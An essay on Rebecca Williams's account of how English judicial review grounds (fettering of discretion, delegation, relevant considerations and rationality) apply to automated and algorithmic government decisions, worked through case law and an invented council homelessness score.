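# Rebecca Williams on fettering of discretion, relevant considerations and rationality in automated government decisions

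## Williams's question and the law it starts from

Automated decision-making in government covers any decision that a computer system makes, or helps to make, for a public body. The system may be little more than an official checklist in software, or it may be a statistical model that even its designers struggle to understand. English law has no general statute on the subject. The Law Commission, the statutory body that recommends changes to the law, says in its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) that public law developed to hold human officials to account and that fundamental questions about automated systems remain unanswered. One is whether an authority may lawfully use such a system to carry out a particular statutory function.

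Rebecca Williams is Professor of Public Law and Criminal Law at the University of Oxford, in association with Pembroke College. According to her Oxford Faculty of Law profile, her work increasingly concerns how the law must develop to keep pace with technology, particularly algorithmic decisions.

In *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (October 2021), Williams asked how public law can let government use automated decisions well while limiting their risks. A year earlier, the pandemic had disrupted school examinations and an algorithm had generated A-level grades instead. After a public outcry, the authorities dropped it in favour of teachers' assessments. Williams did not expect such systems to disappear, because public money is short and software decides more cheaply than staff. She did not want them to disappear either, and pointed out that machine learning was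 already useful in medicine.

The article is one of several pieces Williams has written on the subject. Her conference slides, the University of Oxford's *Developing Law and Regulation for Technology* (2021), list a practitioners' note on public sector automation with the computer scientist Thomas Melham, and a briefing paper with Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards. The briefing paper informed the Legal Education Foundation's response when the Law Commission consulted on its future programme, so Williams contributed in a small way to the discussion that led to the Commission's present project. *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, a chapter by David Freeman Engstrom and Williams, appeared in *The Oxford Handbook of Algorithmic Governance and the Law* in February 2026.

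### Judicial review and its grounds

Judicial review is a court's check on whether a public body acted lawfully. Williams compares it to refereeing. The judge steps in when a public body breaks a rule but does not decide which side deserved to win. A family has no claim merely because it thinks a housing officer chose badly. It may have one if the officer lacked the power to decide, refused to hear the family, or relied on something the law excludes. Even a successful claim usually leads only to a fresh decision, which may be the same as the first.

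The procedure suits this narrow task. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, Lord Sales (2025) noted that judges in these cases work mostly from written evidence, rarely hear witnesses and do not ordinarily order the parties to disclose documents. They rely instead on the public body's duty of candour, which requires it to explain all the relevant facts to the court. Lord Sales sits on the UK Supreme Court, so his lecture, though not binding, is a well-informed forecast of how judges may reason.

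Williams stresses that judicial review guides public bodies in advance as well as correcting them afterwards. This matters for her question because a council buying software wants to know beforehand how it may use it.

The rules that a court enforces go by the name of grounds of review. Williams lists them roughly as follows:

- The public body must have jurisdiction, that is, the legal power to make the decision.
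- It must not fetter its discretion or delegate it unlawfully.
- It must follow a fair procedure, which means avoiding bias, hearing from the right people and sometimes giving reasons.
- It must take into account all the right considerations and only the right ones.
- Its decision must be reasonable or, in some cases, proportionate.

Sales gives nearly the same list, with the use of powers for their proper purposes as a separate item, so Sales and Williams start from much the same rules. Bias, as a ground of review, refers to a decision-maker's stake in the outcome. But when people complain that an algorithm is biased, they usually mean that it treats one group worse than another, and Williams expects the legal ground of bias to be of little help with that. Much therefore depends on other grounds, three of which are central here.

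Fettering of discretion is first on her list. Discretion is the freedom to choose that a statute leaves to an official, often by the word "may". A public body fetters it by binding itself in advance, for example through a rigid policy, so that it no longer considers individual cases. Under the orthodox rule, which the House of Lords stated in *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a public body may have a policy and generally follow it, as long as it does not refuse to listen to someone who asks for an exception. Unlawful delegation is closely related and occurs when the body lets someone or something else take a decision that the law gave to a particular person.

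A relevant consideration is a factor that the decision-maker must or may take into account, and an irrelevant one is a factor that it must leave out. Under the orthodox rule, the court decides which factors fall into each category from what the statute says and implies, and leaves the weight of each relevant factor to the decision-maker.

Under the orthodox rule, a court intervenes for irrationality only if the decision lies outside the range open to a reasonable decision-maker, or if the reasoning behind it is indefensible. Lawyers often call this *Wednesbury* unreasonableness, after a 1940s case. Proportionality is a stricter test that applies mainly where human rights are at stake. The court considers whether a measure suits its aim, is necessary and strikes a fair balance.

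Deference is the latitude a court leaves to a public body's own judgment. The orthodox rules allow a good deal of it, most obviously the rules on weight and rationality. A large part of Williams's article is about how much deference should remain once a computer system does the weighing.

### The statutes around the common law

Judges developed these grounds case by case, as part of the common law. When Williams wrote, claimants had mostly relied on statutes to challenge automated systems. Her main English example is *Bridges*, in which the Court of Appeal held in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The court relied on the right to private life and on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to equality when they exercise their functions. Williams expected the common law to become more important, both in its own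 right and in interpreting vague statutory phrases such as "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Parliament has since changed one of the statutory limits Williams described. Article 22 of the UK's general data protection regulation used to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by a machine alone, with exceptions for contract, consent and legal authorisation. Williams concluded that an authority would need a specific legal basis to rely wholly on automation. Lord Sales (2025) explains in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 narrows the prohibition to especially sensitive information, such as medical records. For other personal data, an organisation may automate decisions if it informs people about them and lets people make representations, contest the result and obtain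 human intervention.

Her account of data protection law is therefore out of date on this point, but the change makes her main question more pressing because public bodies now face weaker statutory limits on full automation. The UK also has no equivalent of the European Union's AI Act. Sales expects judicial review to fill some of the gap.

### Written rules and learned patterns

Williams points out that even a decision tree on paper is an algorithm, and that public authorities have long used such tools. One of her examples is a form for sorting prisoners into security categories. In her University of Oxford slides, she concludes that lawyers should not assume a case is new merely because it involves automation.

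Who or what produces the rules does matter to Williams. In a rules-based system, people write them as "if–then" instructions. Sales gives the example of a grant towards pensioners' electricity bills. If an applicant meets condition A, the program produces result B, and no official needs to look at the file. The program may be long and complicated, but the people who write it control every step, and a patient reader can trace how a given input led to a given output.

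In a machine-learning system, by contrast, developers supply data, typically records of past cases, and an algorithm builds a mathematical model from them. In deep learning, one type of machine learning, the model consists of connected layers. The first layer takes in the data, the last gives the result, and the hidden layers between them contain linked nodes. Nobody writes a rule for each link. A developer can observe that the model tends to rate certain people as high risk without being able to explain why it gave a particular person that rating in terms an official or a judge would recognise as a reason.

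Because of this contrast, Williams expects automation to reduce deference in judicial review. She calls this perhaps counterintuitive, since we tend to think automation makes decisions more obscure. But before anyone can program a rules-based system, somebody has to spell out criteria that a human official might apply without putting them into words. A court can then examine the written criteria, and people can challenge choices that used to be hidden in an official's general judgment. Williams regards the reduced deference as a drawback worth accepting.

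With machine learning, the criteria may stay hidden, but people still choose and label much of the training data and can measure how well the finished system performs. Those choices and measurements leave a record, whereas an official's private assumptions usually do not. Automated systems can be "simultaneously more and less transparent than the human equivalent", according to the University of Oxford slides.

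Williams shows that a rules-based system contains more for a court to review than one that learns its rules, but getting the system before a court is a separate practical problem. Sales identifies three sources of opacity: a supplier may keep its system secret to protect intellectual property, the people examining it may be unable to read code, or the system may be too complex for any human to understand. Only the last has much to do with whether the rules are written or learned. A simple points table is as hidden from a claimant as a neural network if the supplier's contract keeps it confidential.

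### Human error and an invented council

Williams does not think automation is wrong in itself. The alternative is a human official, and she notes that officials act on hunches, have conscious and unconscious prejudices, and treat like cases differently. She cites research on judges in juvenile cases as evidence that even how a favourite football team is doing can affect a decision. If a system makes decisions better informed and more consistent, she finds it hard to call that a step in the wrong direction.

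Williams thinks that errors in machine-learning systems call for particular wariness. Officials are supposed to judge objectively, even if prejudice sometimes gets in the way, but a system that learns from past decisions learns to reproduce whatever prejudice they contained. Its bias is also easier to measure than a person's, which Williams thinks strengthens the duty to deal with it. A system with a lower error rate than any official may still harm more people, because it makes many more decisions.

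The point about scale applies to simple systems too. Australia's Robodebt programme, which recovered supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, wrongly assumed that each person's income was spread evenly over the reporting periods. This was simple arithmetic that anyone could have written down, which made the mistake possible to find but did not stop it from spreading. The government later refunded 740 million Australian dollars to more than 381,000 people, according to Sales.

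In an invented example, a council scores households from 0 to 100 for their risk of homelessness and gives a caseworker only to those scoring 60 or more. In a rules-based version, officials would decide how many points to give for factors such as rent arrears or an eviction notice. In a machine-learning version, the developer would train a program on records of earlier households to identify which features tended to go with homelessness. Either way, a household scoring 58 gets no caseworker. The setting is realistic enough, as a 2019 *Guardian* investigation cited by Williams found algorithms in use in 140 of 408 UK councils.

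### Who should adapt the law

Participants in this debate disagree about how far the existing grounds of judicial review can be extended to automated government decisions, and whether judges or Parliament should extend them, but none proposes to abandon judicial review.

Williams argues that courts can use the existing grounds of judicial review to control automated decisions if they make those grounds more precise and, in places, defer less to public bodies. She expects that judges will need to understand the technology in detail to do this.

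Two earlier writers also looked to existing law. Marion Oswald argued in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* (2018) that long-standing rules on discretionary power, reinterpreted for a new context, can guide lawyers, scientists and officials. Jennifer Cobbe, in *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019), was more tentative about how English law would apply. She still used it, along with data protection law and a technical account of the systems, to develop questions that a reviewing court could ask.

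Sales expects the courts to adapt established principles case by case. He thinks Parliament is better placed to give guidance on the factors that a decision-maker must consider, but doubts that it will find the time.

The Law Commission has the least confidence in the courts. It considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions, and may recommend legislation at the end of its project on the subject.

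## Whether a score or an algorithm is an unlawful fixed policy

A council that gives caseworkers only to households scoring 60 or more has adopted a policy. The rule against fettering applies to that policy whether a clerk or a computer adds up the points, but it does not forbid numerical thresholds. In *British Oxygen*, a ministry that could give grants for industrial equipment refused to pay for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords let the ministry keep its threshold as long as it would listen to an applicant who had something new to say.

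Williams treats that decision as the orthodox position on a spectrum. Policy played a smaller part in *Stringer*, a planning case, where the minister could take account of a policy against building near the Jodrell Bank telescope, but only as one of the factors he weighed. She puts *EK (Ivory Coast) v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2014), in which the Court of Appeal accepted a nearly automatic refusal, at the other end.

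### The refusal in *EK (Ivory Coast)*

The case concerned a student from the Ivory Coast whose first college lost its authority to sponsor foreign students. The Home Office gave her time to find another, and St Stephen's College issued a letter confirming her place. The letter was worth 30 points under the points-based immigration system, and her application could not succeed without it. She applied in September 2012. The college then withdrew the letter through an administrative error and, by her account, did not tell her. Lord Justice Sales thought the official handling such an application probably just checked a database to see whether the letter was still valid. The Home Office refused her application in January 2013.

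She argued that fairness required the Home Office to tell her about the withdrawal and wait while she put things right. Two of the three judges disagreed, including Sales, who later gave the lectures on automation and public law as Lord Sales. He accepted that her position was unfair in a general sense, but he held the college responsible. The scheme relied on colleges' certificates so that officials would not have to investigate, and applicants bore the risk of a college's mistake. The Upper Tribunal quoted his passage on unfairness in *IA/46823/2014* (2016) when it rejected another student's claim.

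Lord Justice Briggs agreed. He thought the duty she proposed would take too much away from the scheme's "simplicity, predictability and relative speed". Lord Justice Floyd dissented. In *IA/48645/2014* (2016), a student relied on Floyd's judgment to argue that common-law fairness should protect people whose colleges withdraw their sponsorship, but the Upper Tribunal repeated Briggs's words and followed the majority. Williams cites the contrast between Sales and Floyd as an example of courts trying to balance efficiency against the individual case.

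*EK* gives less support to automation than its place on her spectrum suggests. The judges were deciding whether the Home Office had acted fairly, not whether it had fettered a discretion, and the rules left officials little discretion to fetter. In *Dharmeshkumar Bhupendrabhai Patel & Anor, R (on the application of)* (2018), Lord Justice Hickinbottom in the Court of Appeal adopted an earlier description of the points-based system as achieving certainty "at the expense of discretion". A government may therefore run a scheme whose published rules leave officials almost nothing to decide, but it does not follow that a council may make such a scheme for itself when Parliament has given it a discretion.

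The stakes also differ. Sales contrasted the student with life prisoners waiting to learn how long they must serve, whose liberty called for more protection. A family about to lose its home arguably falls somewhere between the two. Sales also thought that students could partly protect themselves by choosing a college with a good reputation, whereas a household has no say in who supplies the council's data or software.

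The UK Supreme Court has since limited what a public body can excuse by pointing to a rigid scheme. In *R (on the application of Pathan) v Secretary of State* (2020), the Home Office revoked an employer's sponsorship licence without telling an employee whose application depended on it, then refused his application three months later because the licence had been revoked. All five justices held that failing to tell him was unfair, but a majority of three held that fairness did not also entitle him to extra time to find a new sponsor. The ruling suggests that a public body using an automated system must warn people when its own action means that the system will reject them.

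### Why a human check may change little

Williams applies this law to automation in stages, starting with exclusive reliance, where an official essentially follows the suggested outcome without further consideration. Such an official is not listening to anyone, so an authority will find the practice hard to justify unless legislation provides for it.

When she wrote, data protection law also restricted fully automated decisions, through Article 22. Where legislation authorised such a decision, the Data Protection Act 2018 gave the person concerned a month to ask for the decision to be reconsidered, or for a new one not made solely by a machine. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since relaxed the restriction.

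But lifting a prohibition in data protection law does not give a public body a power it lacks or excuse it from considering individual cases. The 2025 Act's safeguard of human intervention may help a public body show that it is willing to listen, but only if the person who intervenes is prepared to change the result.

Putting an official at the end of the process may not be enough either. Williams draws on *Bridges*, where a human check did not satisfy the equality duty, and on research into how people use machines. Automation bias is the tendency to believe a machine's output even when other sources disagree with it. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because you don't expect it to be wrong. Either could lead an official to leave a score alone despite having full power to overrule it. She describes both as well documented in other fields, citing sources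 that include a medication-safety bulletin and a review in a medical informatics journal. These sources establish the risk, but a court could not use them to determine how often a particular council's housing officers defer to a score.

Williams's main American example is *Loomis*, in which a judge sentenced a man partly based on a score from COMPAS, a private company's tool for estimating an offender's risk of committing further crimes. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that such a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can safely stay in the community. The court also required sentencing judges to explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Williams likens this to the *Stringer* test.

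The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* upheld the sentence because the sentencing judge had given independent reasons for it, although one of Williams's footnotes says the court found for the claimant on other grounds. That makes the case a weaker example of control, because a judge who has already seen a high score can usually find other facts that fit it, and nobody can tell from the judge's reasons whether the sentence would have been the same without the score.

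The English cases of *Savva* and *KM* are closer to the council's situation. They concerned formulas that local councils use to allocate money to disabled people. According to Williams, a key factor in the formulas' legality was that they were only a starting point and were flexible enough. On that reasoning, a formula may be used to propose a figure, as long as officers then compare it with what the person needs.

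Authorities buy software partly to save time, and every exception uses up some of the time saved. Williams expects this to pull decision-makers towards the *EK* end of the spectrum, where speed and routine prevail even if some people suffer injustice. She thinks those people are likely to be already disadvantaged, because the training data record existing disadvantages. Briggs's reasons in *EK* suggest that some judges may also find speed and simplicity persuasive.

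### Tailored predictions and individual decisions

Williams argues that a modern system can be rigid even if it takes account of far more facts about each person than any written policy could. She draws a comparison with medicine. The cancer drug vemurafenib works only for patients whose cancer has the V600E mutation in the BRAF gene. Researchers learned this by studying groups of patients, but doctors test each patient for the mutation before offering the drug, rather than assuming that the patient probably has it.

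Targeted marketing has no such stage. Once a system predicts that someone belongs to a category, the company treats them accordingly, and there may be no way to check whether the prediction is right. Another difference is that a patient may choose to take a harsh drug with a small chance of success, but people cannot really consent, or refuse to consent, to a public authority's prediction about them.

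The homelessness score is an unchecked prediction unless the council adds a check. Even if the program used a hundred facts about each household, so that hardly any two had the same profile, a household scoring 58 would still get the result that suits others like it. If a caseworker discovered that the relative who had been paying the rent died last week, the death would not affect the score unless somebody had thought to include that kind of information in the data.

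Williams also mentions the 2020 A-level algorithm, which worked from aggregate data. Its withdrawal shows how strongly people may want individual judgment. Campaigners had threatened to sue over the grades and over a Home Office tool for sorting visa applications, but the authorities dropped both systems before a court heard either claim, so there was no legal ruling.

Her argument is weaker where she allows that a prediction might amount to true individual treatment if it were as accurate as case-by-case decisions. The duty to listen in *British Oxygen* does not depend on how accurate a policy is. If the £25 threshold had given the right answer for 99 applicants in 100, the ministry would still have had to listen to the other one, and in practice to anyone who might be that applicant.

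Caseworkers also generalise, as a defender of automation could point out. An officer who believes that tenants in arrears usually lose their homes is making a statistical guess, but the officer can abandon it when a tenant explains the arrears. Williams's distinction depends on that ability to depart from the general rule, and an official who never uses it is no better than the program.

### The council's score in three forms

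Sales reaches a similar position in his lecture of November 2025. He thinks that where the law gives a person a discretionary power, it may be unlawful to adopt a system that the person does not oversee. The rule against fettering may therefore limit AI to helping a human, for instance by flagging matters for closer examination. Using a system could be lawful if the official exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. He puts most of this conditionally, and the fettering cases he cites all concern decisions by people.

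On these tests, the council would probably lose a legal challenge if it closed the file of every household scoring below 60 and refused to reconsider, because nobody would consider what households had to say, however accurate the program's predictions were. The council could fix the scheme by inviting households to explain what the score has missed and giving an officer the power to act on their explanations, though the officer would not have to agree with them.

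The council's position is stronger if an officer sees each score and then decides, since this resembles the formulas in *Savva* and *KM*. Its case then depends on whether officers really depart from the score, and the obvious evidence is how often they override it. If they review 2,000 households in a year and change the result for four, the score may be excellent, or the officers may be approving scores without considering them.

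To find out which, the council could ask officers to assess a sample of households before seeing the scores. It could also include some files with deliberately wrong scores and count how many the officers catch. A court would want to know how long officers spend on each file, whether they need a manager's permission to disagree with the score, and whether new information from a household ever changes the outcome. A high override rate proves little by itself, because officers may be replacing a sound score with their own prejudices.

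The council could instead use a high score only as a flag that prompts an officer to look at a household sooner, while everyone else goes through the ordinary process. This is close to the use that Sales suggests, and it is the easiest of the three to defend. But if the council employs only enough officers to deal with flagged cases, households without a flag get no caseworker, and the score is again a hard cut-off.

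This worry is realistic. The Home Office's visa tool sorted applications by risk, and Sales notes that its ratings significantly affected the outcomes. Override rates would not show the problem, because officers cannot overrule a score in a file they never open. The council would need to record how many unflagged households an officer saw, how long those households waited and how often they received help.

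Sales sees benefits as well as dangers in uniformity. He notes that courts have become more favourable to policies that authorities apply consistently, with exceptions for unusual cases. The Supreme Court has held that, in some circumstances, people have a right to a decision under the state's own policy. A program can check each decision against all the earlier ones, which no benefits or immigration officer has time to do. Yet equal treatment is not a free-standing rule of English administrative law, and Sales quotes an older warning that authorities may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". An authority has to follow its policy in ordinary cases and recognise unusual ones, and the programs that Williams discusses are much better suited to the first task than the second.

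### Delegation to a machine that can listen

Language models weaken the link that Williams draws between automation and rigidity. Her argument, published in 2021, fits systems that apply written rules or turn recorded facts into a prediction. A language model can read a letter about a bereavement or a violent neighbour, ask a question and take the answer into account, even if nobody foresaw those facts. Sales similarly thinks that AI in general could put the individual "into a conversation with the administration". He doubts that AI is suited at present to evaluative questions such as whether someone is of good character.

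A model that responds to unusual facts may well take better account of what a household says than an official with five minutes for each file. A court would then have less reason to treat its use as a rigid policy. The council could still fetter its discretion by instructing the model never to help a household that scores below 60, so the claimant's lawyers would want to see the instructions.

Greater flexibility does not answer the objection based on delegation, and may strengthen it. If Parliament has given a decision to a housing officer, a program that weighs the household's circumstances is doing the officer's work. With a simple points table, more of the judgment stays with the officials who wrote the table.

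Williams discusses fettering and delegation together, whereas Sales treats delegation as a separate problem of accountability. In his view, an official considering automation must first ask whether the law allows automated decisions. Under the *Carltona* principle, authorised officials may decide in their minister's name. Sales warns against assuming that the principle extends to machines, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person includes a power to delegate to a program. Courts may also have to settle whether a program's output is legally a "decision".

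Williams thinks the difficulty may be slight where a human takes an active part in each decision. Older cases allow officials to take advice as long as the adviser does not dictate the result, and they condemn a Home Secretary who merely rubber-stamped other people's recommendations. Automation bias therefore matters here too, because an officer who approves everything a language model recommends has handed over the decision, however well the model's recommendations reflect each household's circumstances.

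Parliament can remove this objection by authorising automated decisions in statute. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions for the Secretary of State if an officer is responsible for its operation. A council that wanted a language model to allocate its caseworkers would need comparable authority, or evidence that an officer still made each decision.

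## Whether a statistical pattern can be a relevant consideration

An officer who listens to every household can still act unlawfully by relying on irrelevant facts. The leading case on relevance is *Tesco Stores Limited v. Secretary of State for the Environment and Others* (1995), decided by the House of Lords. Three companies wanted to build a superstore in Witney, and Tesco had offered to pay for a new road. The Secretary of State gave the offer little weight, and Tesco lost. Estates Gazette summarised the ruling as saying that courts decide what is relevant, but weight is "entirely for the decision maker" unless the result is unreasonable in the *Wednesbury* sense. According to *Tesco Stores Ltd v Secretary of State for the Environment and Others*, an authority may even give a relevant factor no weight if it has rational planning grounds for doing so.

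The classic example of an irrelevant factor is a teacher's red hair. Lord Greene used it in *Wednesbury*, taking it from a 1926 case in which the Court of Appeal allowed a council to dismiss its married women teachers. That court thought red hair obviously irrelevant but marriage a proper factor. Oswald remarks that we would all be aghast at the decision now. Judges' sense of relevance therefore changes over time, and a system that learns from old decisions learns the standards of relevance applied in them.

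Williams complains that the law is unclear even about a factor as familiar as cost, and her examples are *Barry* and *Tandy*. In *Barry*, Gloucestershire County Council had assessed a disabled man of 79 as needing help with cleaning and laundry, then withdrew the help because it was short of money. The House of Lords sided with the council by three to two, according to Legal Action Group's *R v Gloucestershire CC ex p Barry*. But The Independent's *Resources might be relevant in assessing need for care* (1997) noted that although a council could take its resources into account when deciding what arrangements were necessary, a shortage of money did not excuse it from making them once it had decided. In *Tandy*, which concerned a duty to educate children who were too ill for school, the House of Lords (1998) held that East Sussex could not cut a sick girl's home tuition to save money.

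The two cases are easier to reconcile than she suggests. The education statute defined suitable education by the child's age, ability, aptitude and special needs, which excluded the council's budget. But *KM*, the later case about formulas for disabled people's budgets, supports her complaint. The UK Supreme Court divided the assessment into four stages and treated resources as relevant to the second, which is about whether the council needs to provide anything. Brick Court Chambers (2012), a set of barristers, reported that the justices had doubted whether councils could consider resources when first assessing need, which many people had understood *Barry* to allow. A council program that lowered everyone's need score when the budget ran short would therefore be hard to defend in court.

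### When an officer relies on the output

Williams says relevance can matter twice in an automated decision, first when the system relies on its inputs and again when an officer decides how far to rely on its output.

Williams thinks an output's relevance may depend on how good it is, and she uses a toy system to show that "good" has several meanings. The system has to pick out pictures of suns and reject pictures of lightning bolts. It finds 4 of the 14 suns and misses the other 10. It rejects 6 of the 9 bolts and wrongly accepts the other 3.

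| Measure | What it counts | Result | Equivalent for the homelessness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Suns found, out of all suns | 4/14 (29%) | Share of families heading for homelessness that the program flags |
| Specificity | Bolts rejected, out of all bolts | 6/9 (67%) | Share of safe families that it leaves unflagged |
| Precision | Real suns, out of everything accepted | 4/7 (57%) | Share of flagged families that were really at risk |
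| Negative predictive value | Real bolts, out of everything rejected | 6/16 (38%) | Share of unflagged families that were really safe |
| Accuracy | Correct answers, out of all pictures | 10/23 (43%) | Share of all families that it classified correctly |

A footnote adds the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which comes to 8/21 here, or 38%.

A program that called every picture a sun would be right about 14 of 23 pictures (61%), well above the toy system's 43%, but it would never reject a bolt.

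The toy system's precision of 57% also makes it look better than it is. Since 61% of the pictures are suns, a picture the system accepts is slightly less likely to be a sun than one picked at random. Anyone who trusted its answers would make more mistakes than someone who always guessed "sun". A court could call such an output irrelevant without choosing among the measures.

A better system makes the choice harder to avoid. Suppose the council's program examines 1,000 households, 50 of which will lose their homes. It flags 40 of the 50, along with 95 households that were in no danger. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90%, but its precision is only 30%, because there are far more safe households. Its accuracy is 89.5%, while a program that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate.

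Which figure matters depends on what the council does with a flag. If an officer rings each flagged household, 95 unnecessary calls do little harm, and the council should worry more about the ten families it missed. If a flag leads to a fraud investigation, seven in ten of the people investigated will have done nothing to deserve it, and precision matters more. Williams makes a similar point about cancer, where a missed case may be worse than a false alarm. She asks whether an output becomes relevant when it is accurate, precise or sensitive. She expects the answer to vary with the context, and leaves open which measure public law should apply in each.

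A council could reply that the program's quality affects only the weight its score deserves. The score would be relevant because it has something to do with homelessness, and the council would decide how far to trust a program with 30% precision. Under *Tesco*, a court could then intervene only if that trust was irrational. Williams treats quality as part of relevance, so the judge would decide whether the program is good enough. She does not defend this approach at any length, though it could considerably reduce judicial deference.

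Even a very accurate output may be irrelevant if it doesn't address the question the official has to decide. Sales warns that an official who uses an output for a decision it was not meant to support may be relying on an irrelevant consideration, and that one who looks only at the output may miss relevant ones. Oswald gives the example of a custody officer, who may refuse to release someone after charge if there are reasonable grounds for believing that detention is necessary to prevent an offence. A forecast of reoffending is relevant to whether detention is necessary but does not settle it. She adds that a model trained on men's records may have little relevance to women.

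### HP Sauce and the changed phone number

A system can also score well for bad reasons. Oswald describes an experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin with programs that classified texts as about Christianity or atheism. One did well in testing by relying on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Re". People who saw only the accuracy figures tended to choose that program over a better one. Users who knew the subject could spot the problem once they saw the basis for individual predictions.

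Williams uses the example of a marketing company that surveyed people on each side of the 2016 Brexit referendum about their favourite brands. HP Sauce came top among those who favoured leaving. Williams can hardly imagine a public decision to which someone's vote would be relevant, but she supposes there is one and asks whether a system could then treat buying HP Sauce as a relevant consideration in itself. People hope that the factors they rely on contribute causally to the outcome, and by that standard buying HP Sauce looks impermissible as a consideration. But a system that used it might be more accurate than an official.

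Oswald quotes the criminologist Richard Berk, who thinks that a model may use shoe size if it predicts reoffending, and that why it does so is "immaterial". A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2017) argues that US officials need not show causation if their system serves a well-constructed objective that is relevant to policy. Daly, in *Big Data in Public Administration*, expects a clash between technologists who celebrate correlation and lawyers who insist on causation. Williams leaves the conflict unresolved, concluding only that the law of relevance must become considerably more sophisticated.

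Williams's framing exaggerates the conflict, because officials rely on non-causal evidence every day. A gas bill does not cause anyone to live at an address, but it is decent evidence that they do. If someone's vote were relevant, buying the sauce would be evidence of how they vote, though weak, since many people who vote the other way buy the same sauce.

Changes of phone number are a harder case. Suppose the council's program finds that households with three numbers in a year lose their homes more often than others. Unpaid bills or flight from a violent partner could lead to both, but new numbers don't themselves cause evictions. An officer who noticed the pattern might sensibly call the household and ask about the changes. It is much harder to justify refusing a caseworker to a family that scored 58 and would have reached 60 if it had changed its number more often. The pattern may also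 stop predicting evictions, for instance if advisers start telling their clients to buy new SIM cards.

Real systems use inputs of this kind. COMPAS, the tool used to predict reoffending in *Loomis*, draws on data such as the relationship status of a defendant's parents, according to *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*.

Courts abroad have decided whether accuracy can justify using a person's sex. The defendant in *Loomis* objected that COMPAS took his sex into account, and the Wisconsin court accepted this because it made the predictions more accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even though the rule required accurate statistics to support the difference. Neither case was about the English ground of relevance. When Sales discussed that ground in November 2025, he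 cited no ruling that an algorithm's input was an irrelevant consideration.

### What an authority may consider if it chooses

Under English law, decision-makers must consider some factors, must not consider others, and may choose whether to consider a large group in between. On these optional factors, Sales cites *Corner House* (2008), about the Serious Fraud Office's decision to drop an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia, and *Friends of the Earth v Heathrow* (2020), about airport expansion and climate change. In the Heathrow case, the Supreme Court held that a decision-maker who overlooks an optional factor acts unlawfully only if it was irrational to leave it out.

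Most proxies probably belong in this middle group of optional considerations, because housing statutes do not mention things like phone numbers. The council could then use them unless a claimant showed that doing so was irrational. The score itself is probably optional too, though Oswald thinks this could change. In a challenge to the parole of the rapist John Worboys, the court said that the parole board should have sought more information about his offending. Oswald suggests that such information might one day always include an algorithm's risk assessment.

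Sales offers more practical guidance in the form of four checks, which he takes from Oswald. A court should examine whether the human decision-maker has considered:

- whether the inputs have an explainable and ultimately justifiable link to the purpose of the decision
- how well the system performs in live use
- how important the factors outside the algorithm are
- how uncertain the causal relationship is between the inputs and the prediction

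These checks exclude HP Sauce more firmly than Williams does, since it is hard to see how anyone could justify the link. They are less decisive about phone numbers, because the council can explain the pattern and admit that the causal evidence is thin. Since the checks concern what the official considered, the council may then be free to use the input anyway. Oswald expects courts to tolerate inputs with some causal explanation, but not shoe size. She also thinks an authority may have good reason to drop an input that improves accuracy, for example to keep a community's trust.

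Sales also thinks courts should ask why Parliament wanted a factor considered. An algorithm's inputs may cause no difficulty if the aim was consistency, but if it was fairness or dignity, the algorithm is unlikely to treat the factor as Parliament intended.

Data protection law offers another control. In *Administrative law and the machines of government*, Cobbe draws on its principles of accuracy and data minimisation as well as cases such as *Wednesbury*. Data minimisation means using only the personal data that the purpose requires, so the council would have to justify processing phone histories at all. Developers may be inclined to use more data than that. Oswald quotes two researchers who say that there is "little penalty for including additional predictors".

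### Who picks the factors

Policies written by people and caseworkers' assumptions about tenants in arrears also rest on correlations, so always requiring causal evidence would rule out too much. But if a council gives priority to tenants two months in arrears, somebody wrote that rule and has to defend it. If an officer proposed a rule about phone numbers, councillors would ask why, whereas a machine-learning system can apply such a rule without anybody having proposed it.

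Williams therefore wants public authorities, not vendors, to make the policy choices about which factors a system uses. Private companies supplied COMPAS and the facial recognition software in *Bridges*, and they may see the choice of inputs as purely technical. She would have authorities investigate a system's design before buying it, or even take part in the design, and accepts that courts may then defer to them slightly less. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* describes a similar worry that discretion may shift from front-line officials to system designers, data choices and model objectives.

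What a model is trained to predict deserves as much attention as its inputs. A model that predicts who will apply to the council as homeless will miss people who sleep on friends' sofas and never apply. A developer who chooses that target is in effect deciding whom the service is for, but might choose it only because the council had the records.

Approving a list of inputs gives an authority only partial control. Durham Constabulary was open about the data behind HART, its tool for predicting reoffending, but Oswald reports that the model has over 4.2 million decision points, too many for any official to approve. Removing an input may also achieve little if others carry the same information. Without phone numbers, the council's program might detect the same instability from changes of address.

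Williams also suggests that courts might control weight more closely where a system harms a group that the equality duty does not protect. Suppose the program underrates young people who have left care because they have no rental history. Having been in care is not a protected characteristic, so the duty may not help them. Williams would have the council consider the effect on them when judging the program, and it would have less freedom than it has under *Tesco* to decide that the effect hardly matters.

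Williams relies on the equality duty as an existing exception to the rule on weight, but it is a weak precedent. In *Hurley and Moore* (2012), a case about university tuition fees, the High Court required ministers to consider equality properly but let them decide how much weight to give it. Judges would also need some way to decide which groups count. A program with a hundred inputs will treat some group badly, and a claimant can always define such a group afterwards. Asking whether a group is already disadvantaged might be a sensible test, but she does not develop one.

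### Reasons that a language model gives

Williams wrote about systems that sort and predict, and her measures work only if there is a right answer to count mistakes against. If a language model reads a family's letter and recommends urgent help, there may be no later event that shows whether the recommendation was right. No one draws up a list of inputs either. The model processes the whole letter, including the name, the spelling and the tone, so the council cannot vet every factor in advance, although it can remove some before the model receives the letter.

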